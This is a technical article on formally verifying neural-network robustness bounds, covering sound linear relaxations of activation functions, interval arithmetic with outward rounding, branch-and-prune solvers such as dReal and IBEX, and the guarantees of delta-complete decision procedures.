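# Checking neural-network bounds with SMT and interval solvers, and the role of numerical slack

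## Linear bounds on a network's nonlinear functions, and what makes them sound

Neural-network verification tries to prove statements about a trained network for every input in a stated region, whereas testing looks for failures on chosen inputs. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) describes verification as proving or disproving a property mathematically, usually with more computation than testing. The methods that can handle the largest networks replace each nonlinear function with a straight line above it and another below it, then calculate with the lines alone. The proof holds only if every line stays on its own side of the function for all the values the function can receive from inputs in the region.

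Some tools find such a line by sampling or numerical optimisation, which doesn't guarantee that the bound holds, and then use a solver to prove that it does. The solver works to a numerical tolerance, so it can reliably accept a line only if there is a gap between the line and the function. Leaving this gap makes the bound less precise.

### Certifying a classification

A network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers h by a weight matrix W and adds a list of constants b, which gives one number per neuron. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function σ, to each of those numbers. Without activation functions, the chain would reduce to a single linear map. A long-standing choice is the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Another is ReLU, max(0, x). In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class,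 and the class with the highest score becomes the label.

Small changes to an input can change the label a network gives it. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows a picture of a dog that is classified as an automobile with 62% probability after each input value changes by at most 0.05. The paper defines a network as robust at an input x₀, with radius ε, if every input within ε of x₀ in each coordinate receives the same label as x₀. This means that the margin (the score of x₀'s class minus the score of any other class) must stay above zero throughout that box of inputs. A certificate is a proof that it does. Deciding exactly whether a network is robust is NP-complete even for plain ReLU networks, so scalable tools instead compute a lower bound on the margin, which certifies robustness if the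 bound is positive.

Bound propagation computes this lower bound by working backwards. The margin is a weighted sum of the last hidden neurons' outputs. Where a neuron has a positive weight, the tool replaces its activation function with the lower line. Where the weight is negative, it uses the upper line, because subtracting a larger value gives a smaller result. This produces a weighted sum of the values one layer back, and the tool repeats the step until only the network's inputs remain. It can then minimize the linear expression over the input box without a search, by setting each input to its lower end if its coefficient is positive and to its upper end if it is negative. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, give the mirror image of this procedure for upper bounds. The tool finds the range [l, u] over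 which each line has to hold by running the same procedure on the earlier layers.

If the final number is positive, the tool has a certificate. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the lines may have been too loose. Meng and colleagues call a method sound if it proves only true statements, and complete if it can prove every true statement. Bound propagation on its own is sound if the lines are sound, but it is incomplete.

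### Soundness and tightness

An upper line y = ax + b is a sound bound on σ over [l, u] if

for all x in [l, u], σ(x) ≤ ax + b.

A lower line is sound if it is less than or equal to the function at every real number in the interval. This condition does not cover rounding in computer arithmetic.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since y = 1000 is a sound upper bound on the sigmoid. A useful bound is also tight, which is usually measured by the area between the line and the curve. The area under the curve is fixed, so the tightest upper line is the one with the least area under it. That area equals the width of the interval times the height of the line at the midpoint. The best sound upper line is therefore the lowest at the midpoint, where it cannot be below the curve. If the tangent at the midpoint stays above the curve across the whole interval, it is the least-area bound. On the interval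 [−1, 3.5], the midpoint is 1.25 and the tangent there is y = 0.17310x + 0.56092, which stays above the sigmoid. The area under this line is 3.498, compared with 3.216 under the curve.

Area is a proxy for what the user wants, a good bound on the margin. Zhang and colleagues give an example of a small network, with two inputs and two sigmoid neurons, in which the least-area lines bound the margin between −0.079 and 6.073, so the proof fails. Lines tangent to the curve at the two ends of the interval enclose far more area but bound the margin between 0.177 and 5.817, so the proof succeeds. They also compared three verifiers on 20 networks and found that none was best on all of them. Most tools still use area because it can be computed for each neuron separately, whereas the ideal measure would involve the entire network.

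### A candidate line for the sigmoid

One small example will serve throughout. It takes its set-up from Paulsen and Wang (2022), in *LinSyn*, a tool that fits lines to samples and then repairs them. The function is the sigmoid on [−1, 3.5], and the task is to find an upper line from four samples, at x = −1, 0.25, 1.5 and 2.75. Among all lines that lie on or above the curve at those four points, the tool picks the one with the least area beneath it:

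minimise 5.625a + 4.5b, subject to ax + b ≥ σ(x) at each sample.

This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly, but here the answer is also easy to find by hand. The line should be as low as possible at the midpoint 1.25. That point lies between the samples at 0.25 and 1.5, so the line rests on those two. The sigmoid has the values 0.562177 and 0.817574 there, which gives a slope of 0.255397/1.25 = 0.20432 and the line

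y = 0.20432x + 0.51110.

It clears the other two samples, by about 0.038 at −1 and 0.133 at 2.75. (The coefficients printed in the LinSyn paper for this set-up, 0.104 and 0.649, cannot be right: that line has a height of 0.805 at x = 1.5, below the sample.)

Such a line is a candidate bound, meaning that nobody has yet proved it. This one is false because the sigmoid is concave to the right of zero, so a straight line through two of its points there lies below the curve between them. The candidate is too low at every x strictly between 0.25 and 1.5, which is more than a quarter of the interval, and none of the four samples lies in that range.

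The violation is the largest amount by which the function crosses the candidate. Kern and colleagues derive an exact formula for it for the sigmoid. The gap between curve and line can peak only at an end of the interval or where the two have the same slope. Where the sigmoid has value p, its slope is p(1 − p). Setting this equal to the line's slope, 0.20432, gives p = 0.71373 at x = 0.914 and p = 0.28627 at x = −0.914. At the first point the line has height 0.69776, so the curve is above it by 0.01597. At the second point and at both ends of the interval, the line is above the curve, so the violation is 0.01597.

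Adding samples shrinks this number but doesn't bring it to zero. With a thousand evenly spaced samples, the best line again touches the curve at the two samples nearest the midpoint, and between them the curve still rises above the line by about 2 × 10⁻⁷. Checking a finite set of samples can't prove that the bound holds between them unless something else limits the function there, such as a known maximum steepness.

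A tool can repair a false candidate by moving the line. The shift m is the constant by which the tool raises an upper candidate or lowers a lower one, and the slack s is the smallest distance that then remains between the line and the function. For a candidate that starts out false, the slack is the shift minus the violation. Raising the example line by m = 0.02 leaves a slack of 0.02 − 0.01597 = 0.00403. A shift equal to the unrounded violation would make the line touch the curve, which is still sound but leaves no slack.

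### How one false line yields a false certificate

An error of 0.016 is small but can matter. Consider a network with one input x and two hidden neurons, h₁ = σ(x) and h₂ = max(0, x + 1). The score of class A is 0.204h₂ + 0.32 and the score of class B is h₁. At x = 1.25, class A wins with 0.7790 against 0.7773. We want to check whether A wins for every x within 2.25 of that input, which is again the interval [−1, 3.5].

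On this interval x + 1 is never negative, so h₂ equals x + 1 and needs no approximation. The margin of A over B is then 0.204x + 0.524 − h₁. Because h₁ has a negative weight, bound propagation replaces it with its upper line. If the tool uses the unrepaired candidate, the margin appears to be at least

(0.204x + 0.524) − (0.20432x + 0.51110) = 0.0129 − 0.00032x.

The smallest value of this expression on the interval is about 0.0118, at x = 3.5. This is positive, so the tool certifies that the label is always A. But at x = 1, well inside the certified region, the score of A is 0.7280 and the score of B is 0.7311, so the network outputs B.

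The whole error comes from that one line, and the arithmetic after the substitution is correct. If the tool first raises the line by 0.016, the lower bound on the margin drops to −0.0042 and the tool correctly issues no certificate. The weights in this example make the two slopes nearly cancel, so a small error is enough to change the result. In a larger network, an error in one line changes the final bound by that error times the neuron's weight in the backward pass, which can be well above 1.

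False certificates from wrong bounds also occur in practice. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to misclassify 206 hidden inputs, so that certain robustness claims about the networks were known to be false. They ran established verifiers on those claims. On one network with nine such inputs, α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier based on bound propagation, certified all nine false claims in one of its two settings, because a shared library, auto_LiRPA, computed wrong bounds for some layers that average over neighbouring values. The library's developers have since fixed the fault.

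An unsuccessful search proves little. On the same network, an attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each failed to find the hidden inputs, and so did a series of other attacks run afterwards. On average, the hidden inputs were only 0.00026 away from inputs that the network classified correctly, in a box that extends 0.5 in each direction.

### Proof by ruling out a counterexample

The method has to cover the whole interval, and one family of tools that can do this is SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solvers. An SMT solver takes a logical formula that contains arithmetic and determines whether any values of the variables make it true. For the formula "x > 2 and x² < 5", the solver returns "sat" and can supply a solution, such as x = 2.1. It returns "unsat" for "x > 2 and x² < 3", which has no solution. One part of the solver handles the logical structure (the "and", "or" and "not"),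 while another checks whether a given set of arithmetic statements can all be true at once.

Soundness is a claim about all x, whereas a solver looks for a single solution. Negation connects the two. A claim holds for every x exactly when no x breaks it, so the user gives the solver a description of a counterexample:

−1 ≤ x ≤ 3.5 and σ(x) > 0.20432x + 0.51110.

This formula has solutions, including x = 1, which refute the candidate. Raising the line by 0.02 changes the second condition to σ(x) > 0.20432x + 0.53110. No x in the interval satisfies it, and a correct "unsat" answer proves that the raised line is sound. The same logic applies to entire networks. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every SoundnessBench problem in that contest has a counterexample, so a verifier that answers "unsat" on one of them probably has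 a bug.

An "unsat" result must rest on an argument that rules out every point as a counterexample, so an optimiser's failure to find one is not enough. The sigmoid makes such an argument harder because it contains an exponential, and many SMT solvers are built for polynomials. The solver dReal and the interval library IBEX can handle such functions because they calculate with intervals of numbers.

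### Functions without a hand-derived bound

Bounding the sigmoid doesn't strictly require a solver. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) gives hand-derived rules. Where the interval lies to the right of zero, the curve bends downwards throughout, so any tangent is a sound upper line and the chord between the endpoints is a sound lower one. To the left of zero, the roles swap. Where the interval contains zero, the chord can't serve as an upper line, because it crosses the curve on [−2, 2] and runs below it on [−1, 3.5]. The rule instead uses the line through the left endpoint that touches the curve to the right of zero, and the software finds the touching point by binary search. On the example interval, [−1, 3.5], this line has a slope of about 0.236 and an area under it of 3.597. It is sound, but looser than both the midpoint tangent, with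 an area of 3.498, and the four-sample candidate after a shift of 0.02, with an area of 3.539.

Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) report in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* that developers of new certification methods prove the soundness of such rules by hand, which limits the work to a small group of specialists. The paper's system uses SMT solvers to check a method's general rules once, for networks of any architecture.

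Newer activation functions include GELU, which is x multiplied by the cumulative normal distribution, and Swish, which is x multiplied by the sigmoid. Kern and colleagues list GELU in GPT, BERT and Vision Transformers, and Swish or its variants in LLaMA. The sigmoid's curvature changes sign once, at zero, so three cases cover the possible positions of an interval's two ends. GELU's curvature changes sign twice, at −√2 and √2, which creates three zones and six cases. The equation that gave the exact violation of the sigmoid line has no closed-form solution for GELU.

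A tool can bound a function without a new rule for it by splitting the function into simpler pieces and combining their bounds, but the result is often loose. Swish, for example, is a product whose factors both depend on x, and bounding them separately loses that connection. Kern and colleagues measured this effect on a digit-recognition network with Mish, a similar activation function. The verifier α-CROWN, which splits Mish into pieces, certified none of 100 images with its initial lines and 6 after optimising them. Their own method, which bounds Mish as a whole, certified 63 and 66 respectively.

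Bounding the whole function means fitting a line to it and then proving that this particular line is a bound. The digit network has 2,608 hidden neurons, each with an upper and a lower line. The intervals change with every image, so there are 5,216 new lines per image, far too many to check by hand.

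## How interval arithmetic covers a continuous region

Interval arithmetic can rule out infinitely many counterexamples at once because it calculates with ranges of numbers. One short calculation can show that a line lies above the sigmoid at every real number between 0.91 and 0.92, and a search can cover the rest of the region interval by interval.

### Calculating with ranges

An interval enclosure of a function is an interval that contains every value the function takes on a given set of inputs. It may be wider than the true range of values, but it must not miss any. A program builds the enclosure of a long formula from rules for its parts. If x lies in [a, b] and y lies in [c, d], then

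- x + y lies in [a + c, b + d];
- x − y lies in [a − d, b − c], because the smallest difference pairs the smallest x with the largest y;
- x · y lies between the smallest and the largest of the four products ac, ad, bc and bd;
- f(x) lies in [f(a), f(b)] if f is an increasing function, and in [f(b), f(a)] if it is decreasing.

Bounding the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), takes only a few such steps. For x in [−1, 3.5], −x lies in [−3.5, 1], so e^(−x) lies in [0.0302, 2.7183]. Adding 1 gives [1.0302, 3.7183], and taking the reciprocal, which is decreasing on this interval, gives [0.2689, 0.9707]. These numbers are rounded to four decimals.

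The chain of steps is reliable because each interval contains every value the next step could receive. The general guarantee is called the Fundamental Theorem of Interval Arithmetic. *Interval Arithmetic* (Hickey, Ju and van Emden, 2001) states that evaluating an expression with intervals yields an interval that contains all the results of evaluating it with points from those intervals. A box combines one interval for each variable, so with one variable it is just an interval.

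### Rounding outwards

These rules assume exact arithmetic, which floating-point numbers don't provide. A floating-point number has a fixed number of binary digits, equivalent to about 16 decimal digits in the common double-precision format, and even 0.1 can't be stored exactly. By default, the processor rounds each result to the nearest number it can represent, which may be above or below the exact one. If rounding moves an interval's lower end up or its upper end down, the interval can exclude a true value.

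Outward rounding prevents this by rounding each interval's lower end down and upper end up. The intervals become slightly wider, but each still contains the exact result. Mathematicians use the same technique in computer-assisted proofs. The programs in *A Real K3 Automorphism with Most of Its Entropy in the Real Part* (2025), a paper about maps of a surface to itself, also check before each division that the divisor's interval excludes zero, and stop if they can't confirm it.

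Rounding in the wrong direction can make a calculation look like a proof when it isn't one. After its shift of 0.02, the example line is y = 0.20432x + 0.53110. For inputs from 0.90 to 0.92, the line's lowest value is 0.714988 and the sigmoid's highest is 0.715042, so the lower end of "line minus sigmoid" is −0.000054. If a program kept only three decimals and rounded to the nearest, both values would become 0.715 and their difference would be zero. This would seem to show that the sigmoid never exceeds the line on this interval, which is true but which the calculation has not proved. Outward rounding lowers the line's value to 0.714 and raises the sigmoid's to 0.716, giving a difference of −0.002, so the program correctly draws no conclusion.

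Double precision makes the rounding errors far smaller, but the logic is the same. If a program rounds outwards at every step and the lower end of the result is still positive, the floating-point calculation proves that the exact difference is positive for every real number in the input interval.

Computing the exponential function exactly would take infinitely many additions and multiplications, so *Verified Real Number Calculations* (Daumas, Lester and Muñoz, 2007) encloses its value between two partial sums of its series. For x = −0.5, stopping after the squared term gives 0.625 and stopping after the cubed term gives 0.6042. The true value, 0.6065, lies between them, and further terms narrow the gap. The intervals have fractions as endpoints, so the basic operations need no rounding. A proof assistant (a program that checks mathematical proofs) has verified the rules.

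Ordinary numerical software makes no such guarantee. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot (2026) used IBEX and the commercial optimiser Gurobi to solve the same six equations in six unknown angles. For three of the angles, Gurobi's answer lay outside IBEX's interval for the matching solution, by less than 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. An error of that size would not matter in most applications, but it can change the sign of a number very close to zero.

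### When a variable occurs twice

Rounding adds little width to the computed interval. According to Hickey and colleagues, results are disappointingly wide mainly because interval arithmetic treats two occurrences of the same variable as if they were unrelated. For x in [0, 1], the difference x − x is always zero, but the subtraction rule gives [−1, 1] because it allows the first x to be 0 while the second is 1.

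Swish, x multiplied by the sigmoid of x, has the same problem. For x in [−1, 3.5], the sigmoid lies in [0.269, 0.971]. Multiplying the two intervals gives [−0.971, 3.397], but the true range is [−0.269, 3.397]. To reach −0.971, x would have to be −1 in the first factor and 3.5 in the sigmoid.

Splitting the interval reduces the error because two occurrences of x can't differ by more than the width of the piece they are in. If we cut [−1, 3.5] at zero, the right piece gives [0, 3.397], which is exact, and the left piece gives [−0.5, 0]. Cutting the left piece in half raises its lower bound to −0.378, and further cuts bring the bound as close as we like to the true minimum of −0.269.

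Rewriting the formula sometimes eliminates repeated occurrences of a variable. On [−1, 1], interval arithmetic gives the enclosure [−3, 3] for x(x − 1) + x, but [0, 1] for the equivalent x². IBEX can make this simplification automatically, though according to its manual, expanding polynomials in full can make a formula much larger. Daumas and colleagues combine splitting with Taylor series, which approximate a function by a polynomial and add an interval for the remaining error.

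Checking a line always involves this problem, even for the sigmoid, because x appears in both the line and the function. The subtraction rule compares the line's lowest value, at the left end of the interval, with the sigmoid's highest value, at the right end. On a wide interval, that comparison is almost useless for estimating the gap at any single x.

### Branch and prune

Branch and prune is a search that cuts a region into boxes until it has dealt with all of them. It starts with the entire region on a list and a description of what it is looking for, which here is an x where the sigmoid exceeds the line. It then repeats these steps:

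1. Enclose: take a box from the list and compute an enclosure of the expression in each condition.
2. Discard: drop the box if an enclosure shows that some condition fails everywhere in it.
3. Contract: otherwise, cut away any parts of the box that the conditions rule out.
4. Split: if what remains is wider than a chosen minimum, divide it in two and put both parts on the list.
5. Stop: if it is already below the minimum width, keep it as a possible solution.

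If the list runs out and no possible solution remains, the region contains no counterexample and the solver returns "unsat". The search ends because the minimum width prevents it from splitting a box forever.

A tiny box that the solver has not discarded may still contain no solution, because its enclosure may be too wide to exclude one. *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) describes a version in which the search stops at the first such box. dReal then returns "delta-sat", which means only that the formula has a solution when slightly loosened.

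On the whole region, [−1, 3.5], the shifted line lies between 0.327 and 1.246 and the sigmoid between 0.269 and 0.971. The lower bound on the line minus the sigmoid is therefore 0.327 − 0.971, or about −0.64. The true gap is never less than 0.00403, but this bound is too loose to prove that, so the search has to continue.

Suppose the search only splits boxes and doesn't contract them. The first cut, at 1.25, gives lower ends of −0.45 on the left and −0.18 on the right, so the search can't discard either half. Cutting the right half at 2.375 produces the box [2.375, 3.5], where the line is at least 1.016 and the sigmoid is at most 0.971. The lower end there is +0.045, so after two cuts the search can discard this box, which is a quarter of the region.

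The region around x = 0.914, where the line comes closest to the curve, needs much smaller boxes. The table shows the calculation for three intervals there.

| Interval | Lowest value of the line | Highest value of the sigmoid | Lower end of the difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.90, 0.92] | 0.71499 | 0.71504 | −0.00005 | split |
| [0.90, 0.91] | 0.71499 | 0.71300 | +0.00199 | discard |
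| [0.91, 0.92] | 0.71703 | 0.71504 | +0.00199 | discard |

The actual gap between the line and the curve is about 0.0040 throughout [0.90, 0.92]. The enclosure fails to show that the gap is positive because the line and the curve each rise by 0.0041 across the interval, and interval subtraction lowers the bound on the gap by that amount. Halving the interval halves this loss, so the lower bound is positive on both halves. A smaller slack would require narrower intervals, and so more of them.

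A search can also look for a real counterexample. Tsao and Talbot's search evaluates the network at the midpoint of each box and stops if the property fails there. The same test would refute the unshifted candidate on the first box, because that line is too low at the midpoint, 1.25.

### Contracting a box

Step 3 can greatly reduce the amount of splitting. Interval constraint propagation uses each condition to narrow the intervals of the variables in it, then uses the narrower intervals to narrow others. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with the equation x − y² = 0, for x in [1, 2] and y in [0, 4]. If y were in the upper half of its interval, [2, 4], then y² would lie in [4, 16] and x − y² in [−15, −2]. That range doesn't contain zero, so no solution has y in the upper half, and the interval for y shrinks to [0, 2].

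Working backwards through the formula gives even tighter bounds. Because y² equals x, y² lies in [1, 2], so y lies between 1 and √2, or about 1.414. The *Contractors* chapter of the IBEX library's manual describes a standard algorithm of this type. A forward pass computes the enclosure of every part of the formula. A backward pass then imposes the condition on the complete formula and works back to the variables, narrowing the enclosure of each part on the way.

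For the sigmoid, a counterexample is a point x in [−1, 3.5] where the sigmoid exceeds the line 0.20432x + 0.53110. The sigmoid is at most 0.9707 on this region, so the line must be below 0.9707 at any counterexample, which requires x < 2.16. The line is at least 0.3267 on the region, so the sigmoid must be above 0.3267, which requires x > −0.73. This first pass narrows the region to [−0.73, 2.16] without splitting it, and a second pass narrows it to [−0.48, 1.79].

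Each further pass moves the interval's right end at least 0.0197 to the left, the slack divided by the line's slope. Repeating the pass would therefore eventually empty the interval and prove the bound without splitting. This works because the example has a single variable and a positive slack.

Contraction can also stall. For example, the equations x + y = 0 and x − y = 0, with both variables in [−1, 1], have only the solution (0, 0), but neither equation can narrow either interval on its own. Splitting x at zero lets contraction continue. If x is in [0, 1], the first equation puts y in [−1, 0] and the second puts it in [0, 1], so y must be 0, and then x must be too.

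IBEX reruns only the conditions that involve a variable whose interval has just shrunk, which saves work when there are many conditions. On a test problem in its manual, with many conditions that each involve few variables, this reduced the number of contractions from 700 to 121. By default, IBEX also ignores a contraction that removes less than 1% of a variable's interval, since splitting is then likely to be quicker.

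### Three conditions on pruning

Solvers use many different pruning methods, and a fault in any of them could give a wrong answer. Gao and colleagues state three conditions for conditions written as equations, f = 0 (an inequality can be put in this form by adding a variable):

- The method only shrinks boxes: its result always lies inside the original box.
- It leaves no box that the enclosure already excludes. If a box remains, the enclosure of f over that box contains zero.
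- It never drops a solution: every point of the original box where f = 0 is still in the result.

The requirement never to drop a solution makes an "unsat" answer sound. If a counterexample existed, some box would contain it at every stage of the search, so the list of boxes could not become empty. A method that always returned an empty box would satisfy the other two conditions, but it would "prove" any candidate line, including a false one.

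The second condition prevents pruning from enlarging boxes, which might make the search run forever. The third prevents it from leaving boxes that the enclosure excludes, which might make the solver report a solution where there is nothing close to one. In the paper's example, a pruning method for x² + 1 = 0 on [−1, 1] returns the single point x = 1. This loses no solutions, because there are none, but the left-hand side is 2 at that point. Gao and colleagues prove that a search with a small enough minimum width gives correct answers, under their definition that allows a tolerance, exactly when its pruning method meets all three conditions.

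### What dReal, IBEX and RealPaver are for

The search so far assumes that every condition must hold at once. Many verification questions also contain an "or". An input is a counterexample to robustness if class B beats the correct class, or class C does, and so on. Checking an upper and a lower line together also needs an "or", because a counterexample could cross either one:

−1 ≤ x ≤ 3.5 and (σ(x) > 0.20432x + 0.53110 or σ(x) < 0.15x + 0.40).

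dReal handles such formulas by combining interval search with a SAT solver, a program that works out which combinations of true and false satisfy a logical formula. Gao and colleagues describe the procedure. The solver first replaces each arithmetic statement with a letter, here p for "the sigmoid is above the upper line" and q for "the sigmoid is below the lower line". The SAT solver doesn't know what the letters mean. It finds that making p true would satisfy "p or q", and the interval search then looks for an x that makes the statement behind p true.

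Branch and prune finds no such x, so the SAT solver tries another combination, this time with q true. The interval search finds no solution there either. dReal returns "unsat" only when the interval search has ruled out every combination that would satisfy the logical formula. If the search can't rule one out, dReal returns "delta-sat".

dReal uses existing libraries for much of this work. As Zufferey (2016), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedure and dReal*, explains, it calculates with intervals of double-precision numbers, takes rounding errors into account, and uses the libraries IBEX and CAPD. The project's own page for dReal shows a formula with two variables, a sine, a cosine and an arcsine, adapted from the computer-checked proof of a conjecture about packing spheres. The tool answers "unsat" in less than a second.

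IBEX is a library for describing sets of solutions. Its *Introduction* describes three layers: a calculator for functions of intervals, a collection of contraction methods that programmers can combine, and ready-made programs for solving and optimisation. Its solver, IbexSolve, covers all the solutions of a system with boxes and sorts the boxes by what it has proved about them, rather than returning a yes or a no. For the disc x² + y² ≤ 1, it returned 11,629 boxes entirely inside the disc and 8,941 narrow ones along the edge, in 2.4 seconds.

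To check that a line lies above the sigmoid, the user asks IbexSolve for all x in the region where the line minus the sigmoid is at most zero. The bound is proved if the solver finishes with no boxes of any type. An "unknown" box, which reached the minimum width (0.001 by default) before any test succeeded, leaves the question open, as does a "pending" box, which the solver had no time to process. According to the manual, problems with fewer than ten variables should take seconds or minutes, and larger ones may take hours. IbexSolve is therefore practical for many activation functions, which have one input, but not for a whole image classifier.

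RealPaver also uses branch and prune to find all solutions, but it is aimed at a wider range of problems. *RealPaver 1.1* (Chenouard and Granvilliers, 2026) describes support for integer variables alongside continuous ones, and for conditions that apply only when another condition holds or when a variable lies in a certain interval. An engineer choosing both the number of parts in a machine and their dimensions needs features like these. They add little for a smooth activation function on an interval, and the paper reports that RealPaver and IBEX perform equally well on purely continuous problems.

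### Why polynomial solvers are not enough

Z3, a widely used SMT solver, can also reason about nonlinear arithmetic, but its exact methods are designed for polynomials. *Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions* (2014) notes that several SMT solvers for polynomials rely on cylindrical algebraic decomposition. This method divides space into a finite number of regions where no polynomial in the formula changes sign, so testing one point in each region is enough to determine whether the formula can be satisfied.

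In one dimension, the cuts for the earlier formula "x > 2 and x² < 3" are at −√3, √3 and 2. Only the region to the right of 2 satisfies the first condition. The point x = 3 in that region fails the second, so every other point there fails it too, and the method returns "unsat" without using any tolerance. With more variables, the number of regions grows extremely fast, so the method takes a lot of computation even when it applies.

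It does apply to ReLU, which is linear on each side of zero. The sigmoid, however, contains e^(−x), and no polynomial equals that function on an interval. On the example region, where the line is positive, the counterexample condition is equivalent to

(0.20432x + 0.53110)(1 + e^(−x)) < 1.

If we replace e^(−x) with a new variable z, the condition becomes polynomial but loses the relation between z and x. The solver can then return x = 0 and z = 0.1 as a counterexample, since 0.53110 × 1.1 is less than 1, even though e⁰ is 1. The user could exclude such answers by adding polynomial bounds on the exponential, but those bounds would need a proof and would have to be accurate enough not to use up the slack.

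An interval solver needs only a rule for each elementary function that reliably encloses its values over an interval. GELU requires such a rule for the cumulative normal distribution. Because this function is increasing, guaranteed bounds on its values at the two ends of an interval are enough. These rules cannot make a solver exact for every formula. Gao and colleagues point out that once formulas may contain the sine function, whether a solution exists is undecidable, meaning that no program can always answer correctly. Their method avoids this limit by allowing a tolerance in the "delta-sat" answer.

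## What "unsat" and "delta-sat" guarantee

An "unsat" answer from dReal proves that a line is sound, while "delta-sat" does not settle whether it is. The answer depends on how the slack between the line and the curve compares with the solver's tolerance, δ.

### Why exact answers are out of reach

Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Decidability over the Reals*, explain why no algorithm can decide all formulas with sine. Since sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number, these formulas can express equations in whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide all of those. The argument requires variables with unbounded ranges. They leave open whether formulas with sine are still undecidable when every variable has a bounded range, but consider it plausible.

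Restricting variables to bounded ranges does not make the problem decidable if formulas may contain any computable function or constant. The paper's proof, slightly simplified, uses a computer program to define a number a whose i-th binary digit is 1 if the program has stopped by step i, and 0 otherwise. We can compute a to any precision by running the program for enough steps. But a is exactly zero only if the program never stops, and no algorithm can determine that for every program. So no algorithm can decide every formula of the form "a = 0".

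A tolerance removes the difficulty. Suppose we only need to know either that a is not zero or that a is at most 0.001. Then running the program for ten steps is enough. If it has stopped by then, one of the first ten digits is 1, so a is not zero. If it hasn't, those digits are all 0, so a is at most 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00098.

### The definition

Gao and colleagues apply this idea to whole formulas. Given a formula whose variables have bounded ranges and a positive tolerance δ, the solver must return one of two answers:

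- unsat: the formula has no solution;
- delta-sat: the delta-weakening of the formula has a solution.

The delta-weakening of a formula loosens every constraint by δ. Any solution of the original formula also solves the weakening, so at least one of "unsat" and "delta-sat" is always correct. Both are correct when the weakening has a solution but the original does not, and the solver may then return either. A solver is delta-complete if it always stops with a correct answer.

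To define the loosening once for all kinds of constraint, the paper first turns each one into an equation. For the sigmoid, let

g(x) = σ(x) − (0.20432x + 0.51110 + m)

be the height of the curve above the shifted line. A counterexample is an x in [−1, 3.5] with g(x) > 0. The standard form introduces a new variable v, which can take any value above zero up to some number M larger than the maximum of g, and replaces the inequality with g(x) − v = 0. For a non-strict inequality, g(x) ≥ 0, v may also be zero. A "not equal" becomes "less than or greater than", and the formula's "and" and "or" stay in place.

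Weakening replaces the equation g(x) = v with |g(x) − v| ≤ δ. Since v must be positive but can be arbitrarily close to zero, the weakened constraint has a solution exactly when g(x) > −δ for some x. If v can also equal zero, the condition becomes g(x) ≥ −δ. The range of x stays the same. For a line above a curve, weakening is therefore equivalent to lowering the line by δ before looking for a counterexample.

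### Why the tolerance makes the problem decidable

The proof that an algorithm can always produce one of the two answers replaces the continuous region with a finite grid. For a single equation f = 0, it works as follows:

1. Find a distance ε such that the values of f at any two points less than ε apart differ by less than δ/4. Such a distance exists because a continuous function on a closed, bounded box is uniformly continuous, and for computable functions an algorithm can find it.
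2. Choose a finite grid so that every point of the box is less than ε from a grid point.
3. Compute f at each grid point with an error below δ/8.
4. Check whether any of the computed values is within δ/2 of zero.

If one is, the true value of f at that grid point is within δ/2 + δ/8 = 5δ/8 of zero. That is less than δ, so the weakening has a solution and the answer is delta-sat. (If the grid point lies on an edge that the formula excludes, the unused 3δ/8 leaves room to move slightly inwards.)

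If none is, f is at least δ/2 − δ/8 = 3δ/8 away from zero at every grid point. Between grid points it can come closer by at most δ/4, so it stays at least δ/8 away from zero everywhere, and the answer is unsat. With several equations, the algorithm combines the check results using the formula's "and" and "or".

In the sigmoid example, g changes by at most 0.176 per unit of x. With δ = 0.001, g therefore differs by less than δ/4 between any two inputs less than 0.0014 apart, and about 3,200 grid points cover the region.

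The proof uses the grid, but practical solvers avoid evaluating all of it. Brauße, Korovin and colleagues (2021), in *The ksmt calculus is a δ-complete decision procedure for non-linear constraints*, describe a solver that tries one point at a time. It computes each nonlinear function at that point to within δ/4 and compares the result with −δ/2. If every constraint passes, the solver returns delta-sat. If one fails, the solver excludes a neighbourhood of the point in which the function can't change enough to satisfy the constraint, then tries a point outside it.

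### Box width and δ

To prove that branch and prune is delta-complete, Gao and colleagues choose a minimum box width, ε, such that f changes by less than δ between any two points less than ε apart. If a box narrower than ε survives pruning, the enclosure of f over it contains zero, and they conclude that f is within δ of zero everywhere in the box.

This last step assumes that the enclosure is hardly wider than the true range of f, which the paper's definition of an enclosure doesn't require. In the sigmoid example, g changes by less than 0.001 across a box of width 0.0056, but interval subtraction can give an enclosure about 0.0025 wide on such a box. *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) avoids the problem by splitting a box until the enclosure of f over it is no wider than δ, which in the example requires boxes about 0.0022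 wide. If such a box survives, the enclosure of g reaches above zero and is at most 0.001 wide, so every point in the box satisfies g(x) > −0.001 and delta-sat is a correct answer.

### How hard the problem is

A decidable problem can still take an impractical amount of time to solve. Gao and colleagues show that this one is NP-complete for functions that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, such as addition, multiplication, exp and sine. It is therefore as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check, and no known method solves all such problems quickly. The result requires all variables to lie in one fixed range and every expression in the formula to come from a fixed, finite list. Without that list, a formula could nest functions so deeply that evaluating it once would take exponential time.

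The problem is in NP because each grid point is short to write down and quick to check, even though there are a huge number of them. Gao and colleagues show that it is also at least as hard as anything else in NP by translating logic puzzles into it. They represent "p is true" by x > 0 and "p is false" by x < −1. These conditions don't overlap even when both are loosened by less than 0.5, so a delta-complete solver would have to solve the puzzle exactly. If formulas can also contain solutions of differential equations, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, which is probably harder.

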